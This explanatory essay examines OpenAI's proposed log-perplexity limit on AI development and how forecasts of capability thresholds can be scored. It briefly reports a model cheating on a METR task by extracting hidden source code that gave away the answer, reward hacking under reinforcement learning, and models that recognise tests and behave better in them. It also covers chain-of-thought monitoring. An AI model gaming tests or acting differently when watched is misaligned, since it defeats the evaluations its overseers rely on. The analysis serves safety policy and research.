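A developer can use a cheap index to decide when to run a battery of tests, and use the battery's results to decide which scenarios are worth the expense of testing. This works only if the index changes before the danger appears. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes that one very simple measure does this.

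### OpenAI's measure of text prediction

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on log-perplexity "and other measurements". Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We show the model the first three words and note the probability it gave to "chocolate". We do the same for every token (a word or part of a word) in a long text that the model did not see in training. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

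log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity, also called loss, of ln 2, or about 0.69. OpenAI measures loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, teach the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code.

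The middle column of the table below converts each figure back into a typical probability for the correct token (a geometric mean).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could converse fluently |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
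| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | "Further transformative capabilities", which he can't name |

Pachocki is worried about what happens when AI systems start improving pretraining. OpenAI's researchers had been giving open mathematical problems to their models for more than a year before a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 suddenly began to solve them one after another. He thinks a similar rush of discoveries could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring models probably won't keep up. So he wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they can understand and monitor models better.

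### What would refute the expectation

Pachocki's expectation that new abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 is an existence claim. He says he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". If OpenAI trained a model to 0.69 and saw nothing remarkable, he could say nobody had run the right test yet. He also doesn't define "transformative" or say how long to wait.

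The claim is also likely to come true by accident, for the same reason that 20 tests tend to produce a false alarm. If there are 200 abilities that people would find remarkable, and each has a 2% chance of appearing in any one generation of models, whatever its log-perplexity, then the chance that at least one appears is 98%. A prediction with that probability carries 0.03 bits, hardly more than the earlier prediction of "not exactly 37".

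The earlier rows of the table provide less support than they seem to, because OpenAI matched each ability to its level after seeing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale, and Pachocki agrees that this was far from clear beforehand. In Popper's terms, if each new ability can have its own level, the theory gains an adjustable term with every ability and can fit any sequence of discoveries.

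A rival explanation is that models were improving in many ways at once. Between GPT-4 and the models that solved the mathematical problems, OpenAI also developed reinforcement learning for reasoning and let its models reason for longer before answering. Log-perplexity fell over the same period, but any measure that improves with each generation would also have tracked the gains in mathematics.

OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by recording a prediction before training. For example, it could list 50 problems that none of its models can solve and predict that the first model with a log-perplexity below 0.70 will solve at least ten within three months. For comparison, it would give a model at 0.76 the same additional reinforcement learning and time per problem. The prediction would be false if the new model solved only two. If both models solved 12, the prediction would be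 true, but the lower log-perplexity would not explain the success.

Pachocki also makes a prediction that is easier to test. He expects that as log-perplexity falls, current methods of checking models' goals will work less well and models will recognise tests more often. OpenAI already has figures on how often six models wrote that they suspected a test. If a model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 did so no more often than its predecessors on the same test, that would be evidence against the prediction, although a model might suspect a test without writing it down.

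### Comparing one company's figure with another's

Every company can calculate log-perplexity, but the results aren't automatically comparable, partly because models can use different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. If two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, giving it the same probability, they might each have a total error of 200. But if one tokeniser divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, the models' log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, propose a way to correct for these systematic differences. Dividing the total error by the number of characters also works here, and gives 0.2 for both models. OpenAI changed its own tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers weren't sure that its chart allows for this.

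The choice of text matters too. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, observed that researchers usually report perplexity on one large mixture of many kinds of text, and built a benchmark that measures 546 kinds separately. A model's average loss on code and biology could fall from 0.9 to 0.8 because it improved a little at both, or a lot at code and not at all at biology. Pachocki acknowledges that his choice of code gives a poor idea of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what OpenAI trained them on. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that developers train recent models more heavily on code, which could exaggerate the models' progress on OpenAI's chart.

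Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence against Ord's worry. He calculated perplexity for open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. The three results correlated strongly, and his main finding hardly changed with the choice of text. But a company that wanted to look good on one known test could still train for it.

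Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser as OpenAI. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, warned that other companies would need different test texts and a measure that doesn't depend on the tokeniser. OpenAI can't give its private code to every competitor, and a widely shared text soon ends up in training data.

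Even a fair comparison would leave the size of each step unclear. Part of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. For OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 17% if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller falls to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor, so equally spaced limits would allow larger and larger gains between one limit and the next.

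Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, PYMNTS reported. For example, suppose two models answer questions that each have two possible answers. The first always gives the right answer a probability of 55%, so it always picks the right answer, and its log-perplexity is 0.60. The second gives the right answer a probability of 95% on four questions out of five and 45% on the fifth. Its log-perplexity is much better, at 0.20, but it picks the wrong answer a fifth of the time.

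### Gains that the measure leaves out

The most damaging objection is that developers can make a model far more capable without changing its log-perplexity. Pachocki lists this among his own caveats, since step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities but doesn't change its log-perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the objection central to the company's reply on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from IT之家, gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

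| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable by 12 points. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) notes that only the shape of Anthropic's curve can be compared with OpenAI's, because each company uses its own data and units.

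Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on log-perplexity. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its log-perplexity and release date, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. With only three adjustable terms, the formula could easily have fit 19 models poorly, but it explained 90% of the variance. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on log-perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

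That may be optimistic. OpenAI released o3 about 11 months after GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22 points higher at nearly the same log-perplexity. At Ivanov's rate, that gain would have taken more than three years, if the two versions of the index use the same scale. Reasoning models may have been a one-time jump. But companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more money into looking for another such jump, and Ivanov is unsure that his trend would continue if pretraining stopped improving.

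Kaplan thinks this shift would be dangerous in itself. Reinforcement learning with badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developer wanted. He points to Anthropic's automated ratings of misaligned behaviour, which fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit that kept companies on smaller pretrained models might therefore leave them with worse-behaved ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the four models differ in more than size. Kaplan also warns that a model that recognises tests more often may behave better in them. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the pause to find better training methods and then jump ahead when it ended.

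A company could also raise its model's log-perplexity on purpose. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Outsiders would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

### The case for using it anyway

*Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a LessWrong discussion that predates the proposal, includes the complaint that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard collection of text. People were impressed that the model could learn a new task from a few examples, which no perplexity figure had led them to expect. Pachocki could answer that this unpredictability is why he wants a limit. If nobody can foresee which abilities will appear, a developer can't write a test for each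 of them, but it can notice that a model is about to become much better at prediction than any before it.

A claim with very little content, such as "we cannot rule it out", can still justify caution, so one can justify a log-perplexity limit of 0.70 without knowing what a model at 0.69 could do. Log-perplexity can also be measured early, before reinforcement learning has brought out a model's abilities, and unlike benchmarks, it doesn't run out of difficult questions. Compute limits have become less useful by comparison, as Kaplan disclosed that training most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law.

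Pachocki never proposed relying on log-perplexity alone. OpenAI's leaders, who call it their "closest approximation of model IQ", also want to use it alongside other evaluations. Kaplan would instead combine an index of finished models' abilities with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor. These proposals are compatible. If developers had to stop when a model's log-perplexity fell below 0.88 or its index score rose above 140, GPT-4.5 would have met the first condition, and o1 and o3 would have met the second.

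It is harder to decide what developers must do before they may continue. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But he set no first limit, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. An industry standard would need all of these before anyone could accuse a company of breaking it. One usable milestone would be a monitor that catches at least 95% of the sabotage attempts that an outside team plants in a new model's work, at a stated rate of false alarms.

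## Scoring forecasts of when thresholds will be crossed

A developer may need months to encrypt a model's weights, hire security staff or build a new monitor. If it waits until a model crosses a threshold, its safeguards will often come too late, so it has to forecast the crossing. Unlike the statement "we cannot rule it out", a forecast can be checked after a set date. But neither a crossing nor the lack of one contradicts a single forecast of 30%, so people who study forecasting score many forecasts together. This requires clear rules for deciding what happened in each case.

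### Writing a forecast that someone can score

Nobody could score the forecast "AI will soon do a week's work by itself". It lacks an exact event, a date, a probability and a settlement rule, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. A version with all four might read:

> There is a 70% chance that by 30 June 2027 METR will have published a 50% time horizon of at least 80 hours for a publicly available model. METR's own figure will determine whether the forecast is correct, provided METR uses the same tasks and treats cheating the same way as in November 2026. If METR has measured no new model by then, the forecast is void.

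According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR times skilled people on most of its software tasks and gives the model six tries at each one. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

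1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 80 hours has an 80% horizon of only 20 hours, so a forecast of "an 80-hour horizon" means little without the success rate.

The other details in the rule matter too. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR also warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so no model could then have shown an 80-hour horizon, however capable it was. The forecast also needs a clause for missing measurements because METR doesn't have the staff to test every model.

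Changing the tasks used to measure a model can by itself change whether a forecast is scored as true or false. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and Lee later gave it as 3 hours. A forecast of "at least two and a half hours" would have been false on the old tasks and true on the new ones.

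### When a precise rule drifts from the question

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events. One of its best-known questions is Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, which opened in 2020 and now asks about "weakly general" AI. To count, a single system has to do four things:

- converse well enough to win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
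- score at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

In 2020 no system could do all four tasks, and one that could would have seemed impressively general. Language models can now easily do the exam and the pronoun task. But the Loebner Prize held its last contest in 2019, and AI companies have little commercial reason to train a chatbot on an old video game. The date the question settles therefore depends partly on whether anyone runs the tests.

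In July 2026 Metaculus still listed the question as open, with a median forecast of 3 September 2027. Four months later Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*. The Metaculus median is a forecast of when a system will pass four tests, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast that general AI will arrive in 2027. A system could pass all four and still be hopeless at most jobs.

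The question leaves some room for judgement. A "confident credible statement" from the developer can replace a demonstration, and if people disagree, the person who wrote the question votes on it with two AI experts of his choice. These rules make the question easier to settle, but nobody can predict exactly how three people will vote.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The forecasting question settles as "yes" when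 more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists.

A panel vote will stay close to what experts mean by general AI, but it settles the question by opinion. The panellists could argue for years about the same system, and many of them will have retired by 2050. Forecasters who want both precision and relevance can ask several questions about the same idea, settling some with narrow tests and others with a vote, and publish the answers together.

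### Why some scores reward honesty

Once a question has settled, a scoring rule turns the stated probability into a number. The most common is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let *p* be the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is

(*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. If you say 80% and the event happens, you score 0.04. If it doesn't happen, you score 0.64.

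Suppose you really believe the probability is *q*. The score you should expect from saying *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

You can't change the last term, so you do best by making the first term zero, by stating the probability you believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule that rewards this "proper".

Many natural-looking scoring rules aren't proper. Suppose a contest scores people by the absolute difference between *p* and *o*, where lower is better. Someone who believes 70% expects to score 0.42 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%, so the best forecasters would learn to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, the same person expects to score 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

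The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so it is in bits, like the earlier measure of a claim's content. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats near-certainty. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are 6.6 and 13.3 bits. A forecaster who gave it 0% gets an infinitely bad score, which no later forecasts can offset. This heavy penalty suits forecasts of disasters, where the difference between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand affects how much people should spend on prevention.

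### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose Ann and Ben forecast the same ten threshold crossings, five of which happen. Ann gives each crossing a 50% chance. Ben gives an 80% chance to five of the crossings, four of which happen, and a 20% chance to the other five, one of which happens.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for each event that went the likelier way | 0.25 (all ten) | 0.04 (eight events) |
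| Brier score for each event that went the other way | None | 0.64 (two events) |
| Average Brier score | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Average logarithmic score | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |

Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happened as often as they predicted. Half of Ann's 50% events happened, as did 80% of Ben's 80% events and 20% of his 20% events. But only Ben's forecasts could have helped a developer decide which safeguards to build first, because they separated the likelier events from the less likely ones.

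The American meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate these qualities. If we group forecasts by the probability stated, the average Brier score is

calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen overall. For a rate of one half it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's rate and the overall rate. The rates in Ben's two groups are both 0.3 away from one half, so his resolution is 0.3², or 0.09, and his score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. Ann has only one group, so her resolution is zero.

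If Ben had rounded his forecasts up to 100% and down to 0%, his resolution would have stayed at 0.09, but his calibration error would have been 0.2², or 0.04, giving him a total score of 0.20. He would still have beaten Ann. People who check only calibration would prefer Ann, and would encourage forecasters to always forecast the average rate. On the logarithmic score, Ben's original forecasts do better than Ann's by 0.28 bits per event, which is one way to measure how informative they are.

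Forecasts published without probabilities can't be treated this way. The annual State of AI Report, to its credit, grades its own predictions, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025. But how good a full-hit rate of 48% is depends on how likely the predictions were to come true. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and concludes that we can only compare forecasters with each other on the same questions.

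Checking calibration also takes many events. Even if someone's 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, six or fewer out of ten will come true about 12% of the time. Calibration is harder to check for AI forecasts because so many of them depend on how fast the whole field moves. If progress is faster than expected, dozens of forecasts will miss in the same direction, and those misses may all come from one mistake about the pace of progress.

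### What one event says about one probability

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved about a year after the forecast.

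If the event happens, a 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 and a 90% forecast gets 0.01, where lower is better. But the event was only 1.5 times as probable under the 90% forecast, so it gives little reason to think that 90% was the better number. A single event can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

The date is more informative. If the 60% had been spread at a steady rate over 15 years, the chance of success in the first year would have been

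1 − 0.4^(1/15) = 6%

A rival forecaster who gave the first year 30% would gain on the experts by a ratio of five to one. The experts probably expected the chance to rise over time, in which case they gave the first year less than 6%. Still, anyone who gives a 6% chance to each of 17 unrelated events should expect about one to happen, so we need the experts' other forecasts to learn whether they generally predict crossings too late.

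### The record so far

| Question | Forecast | Lead time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's average error in predicting OpenAI's own code | A point on a curve fitted to smaller models | Most of the training run | Very close to the forecast |
| When a model will match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | After 2030 (median expert) | More than five years | A model did it in April 2025, within months. |
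| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% (*AI 2027*) | A few months | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion (*AI 2027*) | About eight months | About $20 billion |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | Eight months | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| How much AI progress would speed up in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times (Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher) | Less than a year | About 1.9 times at Anthropic by October |

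OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 is the oldest of these and the most exact. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI fitted a simple curve to models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used the curve to predict the model's loss accurately. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, grouped by difficulty. Those predictions were accurate too, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another test, smaller models had done worse as their size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI concluded that some abilities remained hard to predict. It gave no margins of error, so we can't tell whether it had the right amount of confidence in its predictions.

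The virology forecast was the worst miss. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters around the start of 2025, and a few months later SecureBio's tests showed that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team. There had been hardly any time for progress, so the experts must have misjudged what models could already almost do, rather than how much they would improve over five years. Forecasters can avoid some errors of this kind by checking the latest scores first.

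thezvi compared Greenblatt's speed-up forecast with METR's estimate from inside Anthropic. METR measured one company's benchmark scores, which may not be exactly what Greenblatt meant to forecast. METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The bottom of that range equals the top of Greenblatt's, so his forecast was probably too low, but perhaps only slightly.

### METR's trend against later measurements

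In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace might have quickened in 2024 to a doubling about every four months. The best model at the time had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. Projecting both rates from there gives two forecasts to compare with METR's later measurements.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured |
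|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.3 to 3 hours (GPT-5) |
| February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 8 hours | 38 hours | About a work week (GPT-6 Astra and others) |

The faster trend predicted very well over 20 months, while METR's headline trend, the slower one, was too low by a factor of about five. Anyone who cites "METR's trend" as a successful forecast should say which trend they mean. The measurements are also imprecise. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

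METR extended its tasks for its latest update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* had earlier put the doubling time at 3.5 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year, and suggested that the faster pace might be temporary, but it has continued so far.

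Real work is messier than METR's software tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The 50% horizon on that work is therefore a few hours rather than a week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's chart or *AI 2027* would suggest.

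OpenAI's figures may show faster progress at lower levels of reliability, though. Its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of tasks that took twice as long in October. If the tasks were comparable, horizons at those lower success rates more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend has predicted METR's measurements well, but forecasters who want to know when AI will automate research should also ask for figures like OpenAI's.

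### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is harder to score because Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote a story rather than a list of probabilities. A story with dozens of details will almost certainly get some wrong, so an error count is not very informative. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead measured the pace of actual progress against the pace in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, *AI 2027* predicted a rise of 13 points and the actual rise was 2.5, which is 19% of the predicted pace. Across all the quantitative predictions, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

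This figure depends on how the graders combine the predictions. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average over all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The result for METR's 80% time horizons also depends on which version of the forecast is used. The horizons were rising at 1.04 times the pace in the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

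In August the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the graders had also removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where *AI 2027* had done badly. Dropping questions whose dates have passed makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it means that comparing the February and August percentages can't show how much progress sped up. A grader who wants a lasting record has to keep every settled question in the total.

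Some of the clearest tests of *AI 2027* come at the end of 2026. The forecasters' central model implied that the 80% horizon would be about three work weeks by then. METR's latest figure is about one week. This looks like a miss whether that figure is a 50% or an 80% horizon, because an 80% horizon is never longer than a 50% one. *AI 2027* also depicted AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by then. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was 1.9, but that covers all causes of the speed-up. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. That would leave about 1.7 for AI alone, which is still close to the scenario's figure.

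Outsiders have also graded the scenario. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) sorted 53 predictions in April and rated 27 of them "confirmed", "ahead" or "on track", but only 14 of those were confirmed. A prediction for 2027 that is on track in 2026 may still fail. Another 13 predictions were rated "emerging", a category with no stated criteria for moving a prediction out of it.

### Near dates and distant ones

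The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report includes a precise forecast for the end of the year and a broad one for the century. In the broad forecast, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, and 2050 was the median date if that happened. The experts put a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. The broad forecast attracted more attention, but it was summarized as "experts expect AGI in 2050", which leaves out the condition.

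The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date is roughly 2057 if we treat the medians as one person's forecast. The overall chance of AGI before 2039 is 0.8 × 25%, or 20%, so its arrival in 2030 would surprise the experts but not refute them. Nobody can give the whole forecast a final score until AGI arrives or the century ends.

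The near-term forecast was settled much sooner. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If 80% horizons have since kept doubling every 3.6 months, they passed 10 hours in November. The experts had expected 8 hours in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2028.

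The experts could be wrong about 2026 and still be right about 2050, because AI could improve quickly at software tasks yet for decades fail at some occupation on the list or cost too much. But anyone who arrived at 2050 by extrapolating from slow progress on tasks like METR's should revise that forecast if their near-term one is wrong. Short-term forecasts are most useful when forecasters say beforehand how the result would change their long-term forecasts. For example, an expert might say that a horizon above 8 hours by the end of 2026 would bring their median for AGI forward by ten years.

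We can also check a distant forecast by tracking how it changes. A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after the next piece of news. Suppose you put the chance of a crossing at 40%, and next month's test is equally likely to go either way. If a good result would raise your estimate to 60%, a bad one must lower it to 20%. A forecaster who expects to raise their estimate whatever the result should already have raised it.

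Large changes to a forecast are fine, but a long run of changes in one direction suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly. In June 2026, Metaculus showed a median of June 2028 for weakly general AI, and the median moved more than nine months earlier in about a month. A single jump like this doesn't show that the forecasters were reacting too slowly. Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions. After publishing *AI 2027*, he moved his median for automated coding later, to 2029, and then earlier, to 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he wrote that the intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all".

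Many others shortened their forecasts after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi complains that they were only making an update they should have made earlier, because the companies had been describing the acceleration for months. He may be right about some of them, but an outsider who thought there was a 50% chance the companies were exaggerating could reasonably make a large update when METR's staff looked at the data and agreed with the companies.

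### A duty to forecast

Forecasting the next threshold is now part of a European regulatory code. The European Union's AI Act sets obligations for the most advanced general-purpose models, and companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Under Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company's framework must describe and justify its "systemic risk tiers", which work much like capability thresholds. The company must set the tiers in advance and describe the safeguards it would need at each one, and Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be measurable.

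For each risk that has tiers, the company must then estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys and forecasts made jointly with other companies. Whenever it updates the framework, it must record what changed and why.

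These requirements give a forecast an event, a date and, through a measurable tier, the start of a settlement rule, but they let a company leave out the probability. A company that writes "between 12 and 24 months" might be 50% sure or 95% sure, and nobody can score the forecast without knowing which. If the company instead wrote "25% by June 2027, 50% by December 2027 and 80% by December 2028", a regulator would have three forecasts to score for every tier.

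The company also decides whether its own model has reached the tier. If it forecast a crossing for 2028 and a model comes close in 2027, it can protect both its forecast and its release date by judging that the model falls short. An outside evaluator could make that decision instead. The forecasts would also be more useful if companies used the same definition for at least one tier per risk, because half a dozen companies forecasting the same event would soon produce enough results to compare.

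It isn't clear that anyone will score these forecasts. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of this chapter warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, and asked for a foresight unit. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that on 17 July 2026 the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed using information about how models behave in real use to support risk assessments. This information could also help settle forecasts about harm, which tests before release can't do.

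### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast of danger may fail because people believed it and acted to prevent the danger. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", whether the prediction helps to cause the event or prevent it. If a researcher warns of a 30% chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack by 2028, and governments respond by securing the targets, the forecast will count against the researcher on any scoring rule if no attack occurs. A forecaster who cared only about scores would lower the number or keep the warning private.

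The remedy is to state the condition. The researcher could say that the chance is 30% if governments do nothing and 5% if they adopt a named set of safeguards. When 2028 ends, one condition will have been met, and a grader scores that forecast and ignores the other. The researcher can also forecast the response. With an 80% chance that governments act, the overall probability is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

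All three numbers can be honest at once, and newspapers that quote only the 30% will make the researcher look like an alarmist.

The *AI 2027* forecasters adopted this remedy in August. They had been unclear, even among themselves, about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, so they decided that their future forecasts would describe what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This protects them from losing points for a slowdown they may have helped to cause, but it could also prevent them from ever losing points. If the recent training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI break the condition, the forecasts are already void. If they don't, we need to know what would. A usable rule might void the forecasts if a law or an agreement between companies keeps the leading developers' training at least 20% below plan for three months.

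Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about which policies work. Suppose the chance of an attack is 40% without safeguards and 20% with them if models turn out to be very dangerous, and 2% and 1% if models turn out to be fairly harmless. If governments adopt safeguards only when models are very dangerous, an accurate forecaster will put the chance of an attack at 20% if governments adopt safeguards and 2% if they don't. A careless reader would conclude that safeguards increase the risk tenfold, when they halve it. The forecaster can avoid this by conditioning on the evidence as well as the policy, for instance by giving the chance of an attack with and without safeguards if a model has already passed a particular hacking test.

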